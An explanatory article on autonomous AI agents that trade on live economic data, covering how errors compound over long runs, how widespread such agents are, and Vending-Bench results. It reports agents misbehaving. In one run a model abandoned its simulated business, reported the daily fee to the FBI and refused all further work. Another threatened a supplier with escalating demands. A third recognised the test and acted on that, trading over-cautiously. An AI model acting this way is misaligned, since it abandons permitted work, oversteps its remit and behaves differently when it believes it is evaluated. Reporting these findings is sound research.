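# Autonomous Agents Acting on Live Economic Data: How Errors Compound Without Human Checks, and What Limits the Damage

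## What does it mean for an agent to act on live economic data unchecked?

Autonomous economic agents are software systems that use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read current information and act on it by trading shares or cryptocurrencies, buying goods or setting prices. The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it collects the data, turns the model's answer into an order, sends the order to an exchange or a shop, and starts over. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, defines agentic AI roughly as a system that receives a goal and works towards it by splitting it into sub-tasks, calling tools such as databases, looking at the intermediate results and revising its approach.

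A trading agent may run for weeks, making hundreds or thousands of decisions. Each decision depends on the results of earlier ones, including any mistakes.

### One turn of the agent loop

Every trading agent repeats a cycle called the agent loop, in which it reads data, decides, acts, records the result and begins again. CNA's April 2026 commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* describes a trading platform that a hydrologist in Calgary, who had never traded before, built with an AI coding tool. The platform pulls in news feeds, web searches and posts from Reddit and Twitter. A language model estimates how likely an event is and whether the market price is wrong. Other code calculates the stake and sends the order. The platform trades around the clock, without supervision, on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, where a contract pays out if a stated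 event happens.

ElizaOS, an open-source kit for building crypto agents, has the same structure, as Yu, Zhao and Sui show in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026). Components called Providers first write wallet balances, price feeds and the conversation so far into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then picks from a list of Actions, such as swapping one token for another. Afterwards, Evaluators update a memory that persists into later turns. The model can use only the prompt and what it learned in training, so if a holding is missing from the prompt, the model has no record on that turn that the agent owns it.

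Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if a certain merger goes through. The agent fetches the price and a headline about a regulator approving the deal, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the merger goes through. The hydrologist's platform sizes its bets with the Kelly criterion, a formula that stakes more when the apparent advantage is larger. For this contract, the share of the account to bet is (q − p)/(1 − p), where p is the price and q is the estimated probability. That gives 0.10/0.50, or 20% of the account. The code sends the order, the exchange confirms it, and the agent records the new holding.

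An error can enter that turn through the data, the interpretation, the order or the memory. The headline may be false, or the price ten minutes old. The headline may also be true but concern a different merger, in which case the real chance is still 50% and the correct stake is zero. No later step corrects that misreading, and the sizing code, working correctly, stakes a fifth of the account on it. The order itself can name the wrong contract or carry an extra zero. Memory errors are harder to notice. If the exchange fills the order but the confirmation gets lost, the agent's records still show no position. This is a state error, a false belief about its own position that the agent carries forward. On the next turn the model receives the same headline, the same price and an apparently empty account, and it buys again.

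Of these mistakes, only the misreading happens inside the model. Most of the others arise in the operating layer, which is everything around the model that turns a user's wishes into an action: settings, prompt, memory, checks, order system and logs. A more capable model might catch some of them, for example by noticing that a price has not moved for an hour, but many would remain.

### How agents differ from older trading programs

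For decades, computers have placed trading orders without human approval. A conventional trading program follows rules that its author wrote in advance, such as buying 100 shares if the price falls 3% below its 20-day average and selling when it returns to that average. The same inputs produce the same orders. The author can run the program on ten years of past prices and see each trade it would have made.

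An agent built on a language model can also read a central bank statement or an angry Reddit thread and respond to events its builder didn't anticipate. But nobody has specified in advance what it will do. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and a small change in wording can change the decision. Testing the agent on past data is also less reliable, because the model's training data may include what happened next.

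Some of an agent's habits also come from its training text. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, a Bloomberg report published in the *Los Angeles Times* in May 2026, describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thought about risk, entry signals and position sizes. The agent kept favouring large, steady companies, and Nesler had to push it repeatedly into the riskier trades he wanted. He had not programmed that caution, and he could not remove it by deleting a line of code, as he could have in a rule-based program.

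Finance firms also make heavy use of classical machine learning. These systems learn statistical patterns from labelled past examples and typically return a score, such as the likelihood that a payment is fraudulent. Unlike an agent, they do not choose which tool to call next. The distinction matters for surveys, where "AI" can mean any of these types of system.

### Approval, supervision and no check at all

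Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action before it takes effect. TrueNorth, one of the projects that Yu and colleagues examined, suggests trades and can carry them out through the user's wallet, but only after the user agrees. Approval stops a bad order before it loses money, if the person reads the request carefully. It also means the agent can act only while its owner is awake.

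Supervision is looser when the agent acts first and its owner finds out afterwards from a message or a log. Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, sends a notification whenever an agent trades in one of its agent accounts, and warns customers that orders may go out without their input on each one. It also offers previews of some orders, so one product can combine checks before and after a trade. With no check at all, nobody reviews the agent's actions before or after they happen.

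An agent acts unchecked when no person approves its actions before they take effect, even if someone reviews the results later. An owner who reads every notification is therefore still running an unchecked agent, because the money has already moved by the time the message arrives. Whether the owner can still do anything about it depends on how fast the price changes and how soon the agent acts again.

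Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central bankers' forum that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

### What a position can do to an account

How much an error costs depends on how much money rides on the price. Imagine that an agent has $1,000 of its owner's money and buys 50 units of a coin at $100 each, borrowing the other $4,000 from the exchange. Its exposure, the amount of money that gains or loses when the price moves, is $5,000. Leverage is exposure divided by the trader's own money, here 5 times, so a 1% move in the price changes the account by 5%. Leaving out fees and interest, the position develops like this:

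| Price of the coin | Exposure | Owner's money left | Fall from the account's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5,000 | $1,000 | none |
| $104 | $5,200 | $1,200 | none |
| $92 | $4,600 | $600 | 50% |
| $80 | $4,000 | $0 | 100% |

The last column is the drawdown, the fall of an account from its highest value to a later low. When the coin fell 11.5%, from $104 to $92, the account lost half its value. Leverage also rose, even though the agent placed no new orders. At $92 the agent controls $4,600 of coins with $600 of its owner's money, a leverage of 7.7 times.

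If the coin falls to $80, the owner's money is gone. In practice, the exchange closes the position by force somewhat earlier to protect its loan. This is called liquidation, and it makes the loss final because the agent no longer owns any of the coin if the price returns to $100 the next day. An owner who had bought $1,000 worth of the coin without borrowing would have been down 20% at the low and then back to even.

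Many builders start with a paper account, which trades at real prices with pretend money. Nesler gave his agent $100,000 in pretend money. Over 30 days it returned about 7%, compared with roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, but the account fell by up to 22% from an earlier peak during that time. One month on one account, with the owner steering, is very weak evidence of skill, and Nesler said that anybody could do as well by dumb luck. Paper trading also leaves out the effect of real orders on the prices of thinly traded assets.

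He also had the agent trade on Kalshi with about $30 of real money. It was terrible at sports and did better on the price of Bitcoin, where it won about 60% of its trades, but it eventually lost everything. A trader can win 60% of the time and still lose money. If each contract costs 70 cents and pays $1 if it wins, that trader loses an average of 10 cents a contract.

### How common unchecked agents are

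There is no public count of agents that trade real money without approval. People have counted accounts, projects and firms with pilots instead, and all of these counts overstate the number of such agents.

The practice is spreading among private individuals. Bloomberg's reporting in the *Los Angeles Times* describes a growing number of retail traders who connect a model to open-source software such as OpenClaw and instruct it through WhatsApp or Telegram. The exchanges Polymarket, OKX, Bybit and Kraken, which earn more when trading volume rises, have added interfaces that make it easier for agents to place trades. Claims about results are much less reliable. One post with 4.7 million views claimed a 5,860% return in two days, which another account later showed to be impossible. CNA's commentary cites an estimate by the analytics firm LayerHub that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets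 on Polymarket. This estimate also calls for caution, because a wallet's trading history does not show what kind of program, if any, made the decisions.

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers' AI agents trade from a separate account. Algorithmic tools had long connected to brokers through programming interfaces, as Finance Magnates noted in *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments*, but brokers had seldom offered agents access themselves. SiliconANGLE, in *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026), called Robinhood one of the first mainstream consumer finance brands to give outside agents sanctioned access. By early July, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, The Information reported. That is fast growth, but it amounts to about one account for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. A Robinhood vice president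 said that customers mostly used the accounts to experiment, and that some used them mainly for research rather than trading.

Crypto has the largest number of products sold as autonomous traders, and Yu and colleagues examined what some of them do. Among about 1,900 crypto projects with an AI tag, they found 1,035 that fitted the description of a trading or investment agent in decentralised finance (financial services that run on public blockchains without a bank or broker). They studied ten of these more closely, favouring large ones of each type. Only three actively traded pooled money: Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena, a live contest between language models. Two others followed passive strategies to earn yield, and five gave advice or simulated trades. At the end of November 2025, Eliza managed about $139,000 and Alpha Arena $42,400.

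Even where a project did trade, the researchers could not confirm that it was autonomous. A public blockchain records what a wallet did, but not whether a program or a person initiated it. The team behind Virtuals, a platform on which more than 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025, told the researchers that few of the agents were at an advanced level of execution. The ten projects were hand-picked, so the "three in ten" figure can't be generalized to the other thousand. The researchers work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investor, and Ava Labs, a blockchain company, so they have a stake in the industry, though their findings are unflattering to it.

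In the same study, people who had bought the agents' tokens across 11 projects were down $191.7 million in total by the end of February 2026, while the projects' treasuries were up $34.3 million. The loss figure is easy to misuse because a token's price follows its popularity, and its buyers do not reliably receive the agent's trading profits. It mostly reflects a speculative craze and is very weak evidence of how well the agents traded.

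The figure cited for established finance is that 52% of firms were already using agentic AI. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* gives it next to an account of Breeden's speech, which makes the figure look like the Bank's own. It isn't in the speech, and comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 203 fintechs (technology-based finance companies) and 149 traditional institutions, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 29% were piloting agentic AI and 23% had gone further. The survey counted agents used for any purpose, so one that sorts invoices counts the same as one that trades, and the most common uses of AI were internal ones such as process automation. In trading and portfolio work, 40% of fintechs and 42% of traditional institutions were piloting or using AI, agentic or not.

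Firms also volunteered for the survey and rated themselves, and the Centre warns that those more enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to respond. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the result better than the press did, reporting that 52% were "already experimenting with agentic AI". Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, argued more broadly in October that claims of AI adoption should be treated with some skepticism without a clear definition.

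Professional traders see little sign of being replaced. In November 2026, St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that they pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have jobs to defend, but their view fits the evidence Breeden cited in June that trading firms for now mostly give autonomous AI lower-risk work such as research. She added that this could change quickly.

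## How do small errors grow over thousands of decisions?

An agent that makes a decision every ten minutes, day and night, makes about 6,000 of them in six weeks. Even a very reliable agent will get some of them wrong. The damage depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether those mistakes carry over into later decisions.

### The chance of a flawless run

In the simplest model, every step has the same probability p of being right, regardless of how earlier steps turned out. The agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from this model, then tests where it fails.

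Two steps in a row are both right with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. The chance of a flawless run has fallen to some level s when p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right. It has even odds of completing about 693 steps without an error. Over 6,000 steps, its chance of a flawless run is 0.999^6000, or about 0.25%. To have even odds of a flawless run at that length, it would need to get about 99.988% of its steps right, which is one error in roughly 8,700 steps.

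When p is close to 1, the length at even odds is about 0.693/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the run from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues use the formula mainly to argue that slow progress on short tests can mean fast progress on long tasks.

Some tasks fit the assumption that one error ruins everything. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to compute an MD5 checksum through 196 linked tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit would spoil the result. At 99% accuracy per step, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. On one provider's servers, the model got 21 of 34 completed runs right, which corresponds to a step accuracy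 of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs there never produced an answer. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but that is too harsh because some were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

Unlike a checksum, a trading account can tolerate a few small errors, but a single error can also do much more damage. At 99.9% accuracy, an agent makes an average of six errors in 6,000 decisions. If each costs $2, the owner loses $12 over six weeks and may never care. But if one of the six leaves a false belief in the agent's memory, it could empty the account. The formula gives the same result for both runs because it only covers whether any error happened.

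### Three ways for an error to cost money

A one-off error affects only the turn in which it occurs. For example, an agent reads an old price, pays $52 for something worth $50, and gets a fresh price on the next turn. The expected total cost is the number of decisions times the error rate times the cost of each error. With 6,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.1%, and a $2 loss per error, that comes to $12. An agent that runs twice as long loses twice as much on average.

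A state error, such as a holding missing from the agent's records, can make the agent repeat the same wrong action. Suppose it buys an unwanted amount d every turn, and each turn it loses a fraction r of everything it has bought by mistake, because the price is falling or it pays interest on borrowed money. The first turn costs r × d, the second 2 × r × d, and turn n costs n × r × d. Since 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2, the total loss is roughly r × d × n²/2, so running twice as long roughly quadruples it.

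A self-reinforcing error grows faster as it gets larger. For example, an agent might buy a token because its price is rising, when the token is so thinly traded that the agent's own orders push the price up. If the mistaken position grows by 1% a turn, it doubles in ln(2)/ln(1.01), or about 70 turns. At that rate, a $5 mistake reaches $5,000 in a little under 700 turns.

Exponential growth is easy to miss at first. After 100 turns, that $5 mistake has grown to only $13.52. A state error can cost far more over the same period, so an owner can learn little about how large a loss could get from its size after a few days.

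### An agent that always reads its holding as zero

An agent might have $5,000 and instructions to hold $50 of a certain coin. Its orders go through, but the code that writes the wallet balance into its prompt has a bug and always returns zero. On each turn, the prompt shows a $50 target and a zero balance, so the agent buys another $50, which would be the right decision if the balance were accurate.

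Each of those decisions would pass a test of the model's reasoning. The model's step accuracy is 100% when judged on the information it received, so the formula for a flawless run would predict no errors.

Suppose also that the coin loses 0.1% of its value between one turn and the next, and leave out trading fees:

| Turns | Spent on the coin | Loss so far | Loss if the agent had bought only once |
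|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1,250 | $16 | $1.24 |
| 50 | $2,500 | $63 | $2.44 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $244 | $4.76 |

Between turn 50 and turn 100, the loss grows 3.9 times. The increase is slightly less than fourfold because the falling price also reduces the value of earlier purchases, so each further 0.1% drop takes away a little less. At turn 100 the agent runs out of cash and stops buying, though an agent that could borrow would have continued. The loss then grows more slowly, reaching about $697 after 200 turns.

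The size of the loss depends heavily on the steady fall in price. If the price wanders with no trend, the average loss is only the fees, which grow in proportion to the number of turns. The agent is still making a much larger bet than its owner intended. By turn 100, a sudden 10% fall costs about $500 instead of $5. Under random price moves, the typical gain or loss grows with the number of turns to the power of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an agent that bought once and stopped. The bug can also make money if the coin happens to rise, which gives the owner less reason to look for it.

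### A quadratic bound from imitation learning

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a rather different setting and found that errors could grow with the square of a run's length. Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert's recorded actions, such as those of a person steering a car in a racing game. But the program's own actions determine what it faces next. If it steers slightly wrong, the car may end up at an angle that never occurs in the expert's recordings, leaving the program with no example to copy.

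*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem with two main assumptions. The program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, measured in the situations the expert encounters, and the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the program's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

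*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal explanation of how errors compound. If a program makes T decisions and has probability ε of erring at each step until its first error, that error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If the program never recovers, it errs at all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing over every possible t gives an expected number of errors of at most T²ε, and the total can never exceed T because there are only T steps.

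With an error rate of 0.1% and 6,000 steps, the bound T²ε is 36,000, which is uninformative because at most 6,000 steps can be wrong. Calculating the sum directly gives an average of about 5,004 wrong steps for a program that never recovers from an error, compared with six if each error affected only its own step.

The square in this bound arises for a different reason than the square in the $5,000 example. Ross and Bagnell cap the cost of each step, and the square appears because a program can go wrong early and stay wrong. In the example, the error is present from the first turn, and each turn costs more than the last because the holding grows. An agent can have both problems. If the balance bug has a small chance of starting on any turn and the mistaken holding then grows, the expected loss initially grows with the cube of the number of turns.

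The bound is also a worst case. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the program's error rate stays at ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and if no single error adds more than a fixed amount to the expert's cost of finishing from there. That amount is small when an expert could recover within a few steps. A mistaken $50 purchase of a heavily traded coin meets this condition, because an expert would know to sell the coin and undo most of the error. The agent in the example wouldn't. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language-model agents, whose training involves more than copying an expert, but it shows why an error rate measured on clean test cases can be a poor guide to performance over a long run.

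### When earlier mistakes make new ones likelier

The formula for a flawless run also assumes that accuracy stays constant. To test this, Sinha and colleagues devised a task with almost trivial steps. The model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

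All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. If a model's accuracy were constant, it would have to be as low as about 95.5% per turn to produce that result. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell as the run went on.

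The model might lose accuracy over a long conversation because the length itself confuses it, or because its own earlier mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone hurt them. Adding errors to the history made them worse still, an effect called self-conditioning. Increasing model size largely solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

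Qwen3 models did not show the effect in thinking mode, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training that rewards correct final answers may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is already in the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned anew at each turn. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect.

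Other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the checking used up the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the check itself. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked, but this task is unusually suited to that remedy because the latest total contains everything the model needs. A trading agent could make new errors if it lost the record of last week's purchases.

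These were 2025 models adding up numbers, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often a current trading agent errs. But the effect is not confined to old or small models. *Pigeonholing* (2026), which tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can steer models into mistakes even on problems where they were initially confident. It gave each model the same problems 50 times and compared its accuracy on each problem with and without the bad context. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between the two was 0.13 after two wrong answers, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A higher correlation means that a model still tends to do best on the same problems, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

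The Qwen3 result does not settle whether to delete old reasoning. In the checksum experiment, Pai and Xian found that gpt-oss-120b's success collapsed when they removed its earlier reasoning from the context. Moving the same text from the model's reasoning channel into its ordinary messages did not help, and the runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 of 196 calls. The two open models thus responded in opposite ways to much the same change in the operating layer, though on different tasks. Anyone building a trading agent would have to test this on their own model, and again after switching models or providers.

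The evidence for self-conditioning is weaker outside the laboratory tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed. They judged that this had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which poses research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. An agent might repeat mistakes for reasons other than self-conditioning, such as having no better idea, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

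If a trading agent were self-conditioning, each bad decision in its log would raise the chance of another. Its error rate couldn't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. But an error rate measured over the first hundred decisions would not be a reliable estimate for the next 6,000.

### Whether errors cancel or get corrected

In practice, errors often cancel out or get fixed. An agent working from slightly old prices will sometimes overpay and sometimes get a bargain. If each of 6,000 trades is off by $1 in a random direction, the total error will typically be about $77, the square root of 6,000, rather than $6,000. This is a good reason not to worry much about one-off errors.

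Small errors tend to cancel out over thousands of decisions only if they are independent and equally likely to go either way. An agent that reads its holding as zero every time will keep buying and never sell. A misleading headline may stay in the news feed for hours, so the agent misreads it the same way on every turn. Fees also add up, because both buying and selling incur them.

Correction makes a bigger difference. Suppose that in the $5,000 example, someone or something has a fixed chance c each turn of noticing the surplus coins and selling them. The error then lasts 1/c turns on average, and the average loss per episode is about $0.05/c², where $0.05 is 0.1% of $50, ignoring the point at which the cash runs out. An episode costs 20 cents if the chance of detection is 50% per turn, $5 if it is 10%, and $500 if it is 1%. If the bug can recur, the objection is right that correction makes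 losses over a long run grow in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square. But the average loss per episode still depends on the speed of the check, and a check that takes ten times as long to catch the error allows a hundred times the loss.

Agents have become better at catching their own errors. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found newer models markedly better than GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. The models still struggled where feedback was unclear. Market feedback is often unclear because a trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether the decision was good.

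Success rates on long tasks may indicate how well agents correct their errors. If they do so well, the risk of failure should fall as a task goes on. Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's data were consistent with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, and took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. One of METR's results fits that model poorly. If the risk were constant and the same for all tasks, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about 3.1 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time, but METR found it to be four to six times shorter.

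Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure declines during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves can't establish this either. If some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant risk, agents fail most of the hard ones early. Those still going after an hour are mostly on easy tasks, so failures become rarer even though the agent never got better at any individual task. Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate the two explanations. When Zhao used this approach on METR's data, an earlier release gave evidence against a falling risk for five leading models, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that repeated runs are independent. These data therefore don't support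 the view that an agent becomes safer once it has run well for a while.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, information in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the false information. The $5,000 agent could miss a similar contradiction if its prompt included its cash, which would fall by $50 a turn while its holding supposedly stayed at zero.

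The sample makes agents look worse at correction than they are, because it contains only 95 failed runs and so leaves out any run in which an agent caught its error and went on to succeed. Another limitation is that a language model, Claude, did the annotation. Still, the study shows that an agent can have evidence of an error in front of it for most of a run without correcting the error. Wang and colleagues also note that in a simulated vending business, every model had some runs that derailed over mistakes such as forgotten orders.

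Agents often carry out a step correctly but start from an earlier result that was wrong. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that analyse data over many turns, counts these errors as a separate category. It was the largest category of errors specific to long runs, which together made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and up to 69% of other models' failures.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer does little against errors of this kind. In the checksum experiment, Pai and Xian had a second copy of the model do the arithmetic three times and took the majority answer. This fixed most arithmetic slips. The runs that still failed usually did so because the main model had passed on a wrong number, and three attempts at adding to a wrong number will generally agree on the wrong sum.

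*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides the clearest test of what does work. Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, processed a ledger of up to 400 records and numbered them as it went. Without interference, it made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. In another 20 runs, each new message included a short reminder of the true count, and every run returned to the right number within two steps.

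The same study suggests that a busy prompt can create such errors. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. Listing the record codes that had already appeared also caused errors in all 20, even though this information was accurate and relevant. In another experiment with the irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, but in none when an exact reminder of the count came before each message. Trading agents may be prone to similar errors because they receive new headlines and posts on each turn, but a small model that answers without reasoning is probably more fragile than the ones people trust with money.

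For a trading agent, the equivalent of Serval's reminder is reading its holdings from the exchange on every turn. But the reminder worked because it was always right, and the agent with $5,000 was given a fresh balance every turn that wrongly showed zero.

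## Do agents recover from their own mistakes in long runs?

An agent that runs a small shop has regular chances to discover its mistakes, since stock and cash can be counted. Researchers have put language models in charge of such shops, first simulated and then real, and left them to manage the same account for months. The work is simpler than trading, but mistakes carry over in the same way, because money spent on drinks that nobody wants can't be spent on other stock the next week.

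### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests language models by having each run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, and can check its bank balance and stockroom inventory. To stock the machine, collect the cash or set prices, it must send written instructions to a second agent. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the suppliers' replies and estimates how strongly each product's price affects its sales.

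Each action moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, counting cash and unsold stock. One person who played for five hours without preparation reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Models have improved so much since early 2025 that these scores are out of date, but the failures are still worth studying because most started with the same small mistake.

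A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to put them in the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours or checking storage again would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model instead treated the error as a system failure. It also misread the rules as ending the business after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused all further work.

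Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, cutting its deadline for a refund from 30 days to one second and eventually demanding $30,926.50. After a similar misreading, o3-mini began typing its tool commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

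Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages on complaints and storytelling. Around message 1,081 it reread a delivery email that had been in its inbox for most of that time, and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

These spirals cost little by the standards of a trading account. An agent that stops working loses $2 a day plus whatever it would have earned, so its losses grow in proportion to time. The agent that always read its holding as zero did more damage because it kept buying. If Haiku had reordered the missing goods each morning, the same misreading would have emptied its account much faster.

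### Whether a full context window explains the failures

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Backlund and Petersson capped it at 30,000 tokens, or pieces of words, in most runs. When the window filled up, the oldest messages dropped out, though the agent could save notes in three kinds of database. An obvious explanation for the failures is that agents then lost track of their business.

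To check this, the researchers compared the average day each model stopped making sales with the average day its context window filled. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. They concluded that growing input length could not be the sole explanation.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. With nine data points, a standard 95% interval for the true value runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The correlation is also strongly affected by one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, on average, but did not fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81.

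The individual gaps are stronger evidence against a full context window as the cause of the failures, because they are so large. Sonnet's sales continued for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. In a separate test on GPT-4o mini, enlarging the window to 60,000 tokens made results worse and shrinking it to 10,000 made them better, although performance still declined over time.

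The text inside the window may still have caused the harm. After an agent sends a supplier a few angry emails, the window contains those emails, and self-conditioning could lead the agent to write more of them. The experiment did not test for this. If the text is the cause, a larger memory would help little, but deleting the failed exchange or inserting a correct stock count might help.

### A simulated year in 2026

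Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the original test with a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The starting money and fee are the same, but suppliers may now overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries can be late, reliable wholesalers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at year's end, so it can't be compared directly with the net worth figures from 2025.

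In a talk at the *AI Engineer World's Fair 2026*, Petersson said an agent takes about 2,000 turns in this test, compared with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks he listed. An agent trading every ten minutes would take that many turns in two weeks.

In the latest available results, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published these results on 15 November in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The Astra figure matches Andon's own leaderboard from September. Andon gives a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra's average. That is larger than the gap of about $970 between the two models, so the order could easily change with more runs.

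Agents have become better at staying on task. In 2025, all the models used their tools less as a run went on, and on average each stopped selling before the end. Andon now reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year.

Agents are still far from the best possible result. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The current leader makes about a quarter of that. However, no person has been reported as earning $63,000 in the simulation.

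Replacing an agent's model with a newer one doesn't always improve its long-run performance. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, made $14,428, about 50% more than its predecessor.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, and its run shows a different kind of mistaken belief. 新智元, citing a post by Andon, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It then treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Some of its suspicion was justified, since the published rules do warn of dishonest suppliers. Andon attributed the poor score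 partly to this caution and partly to a worse memory.

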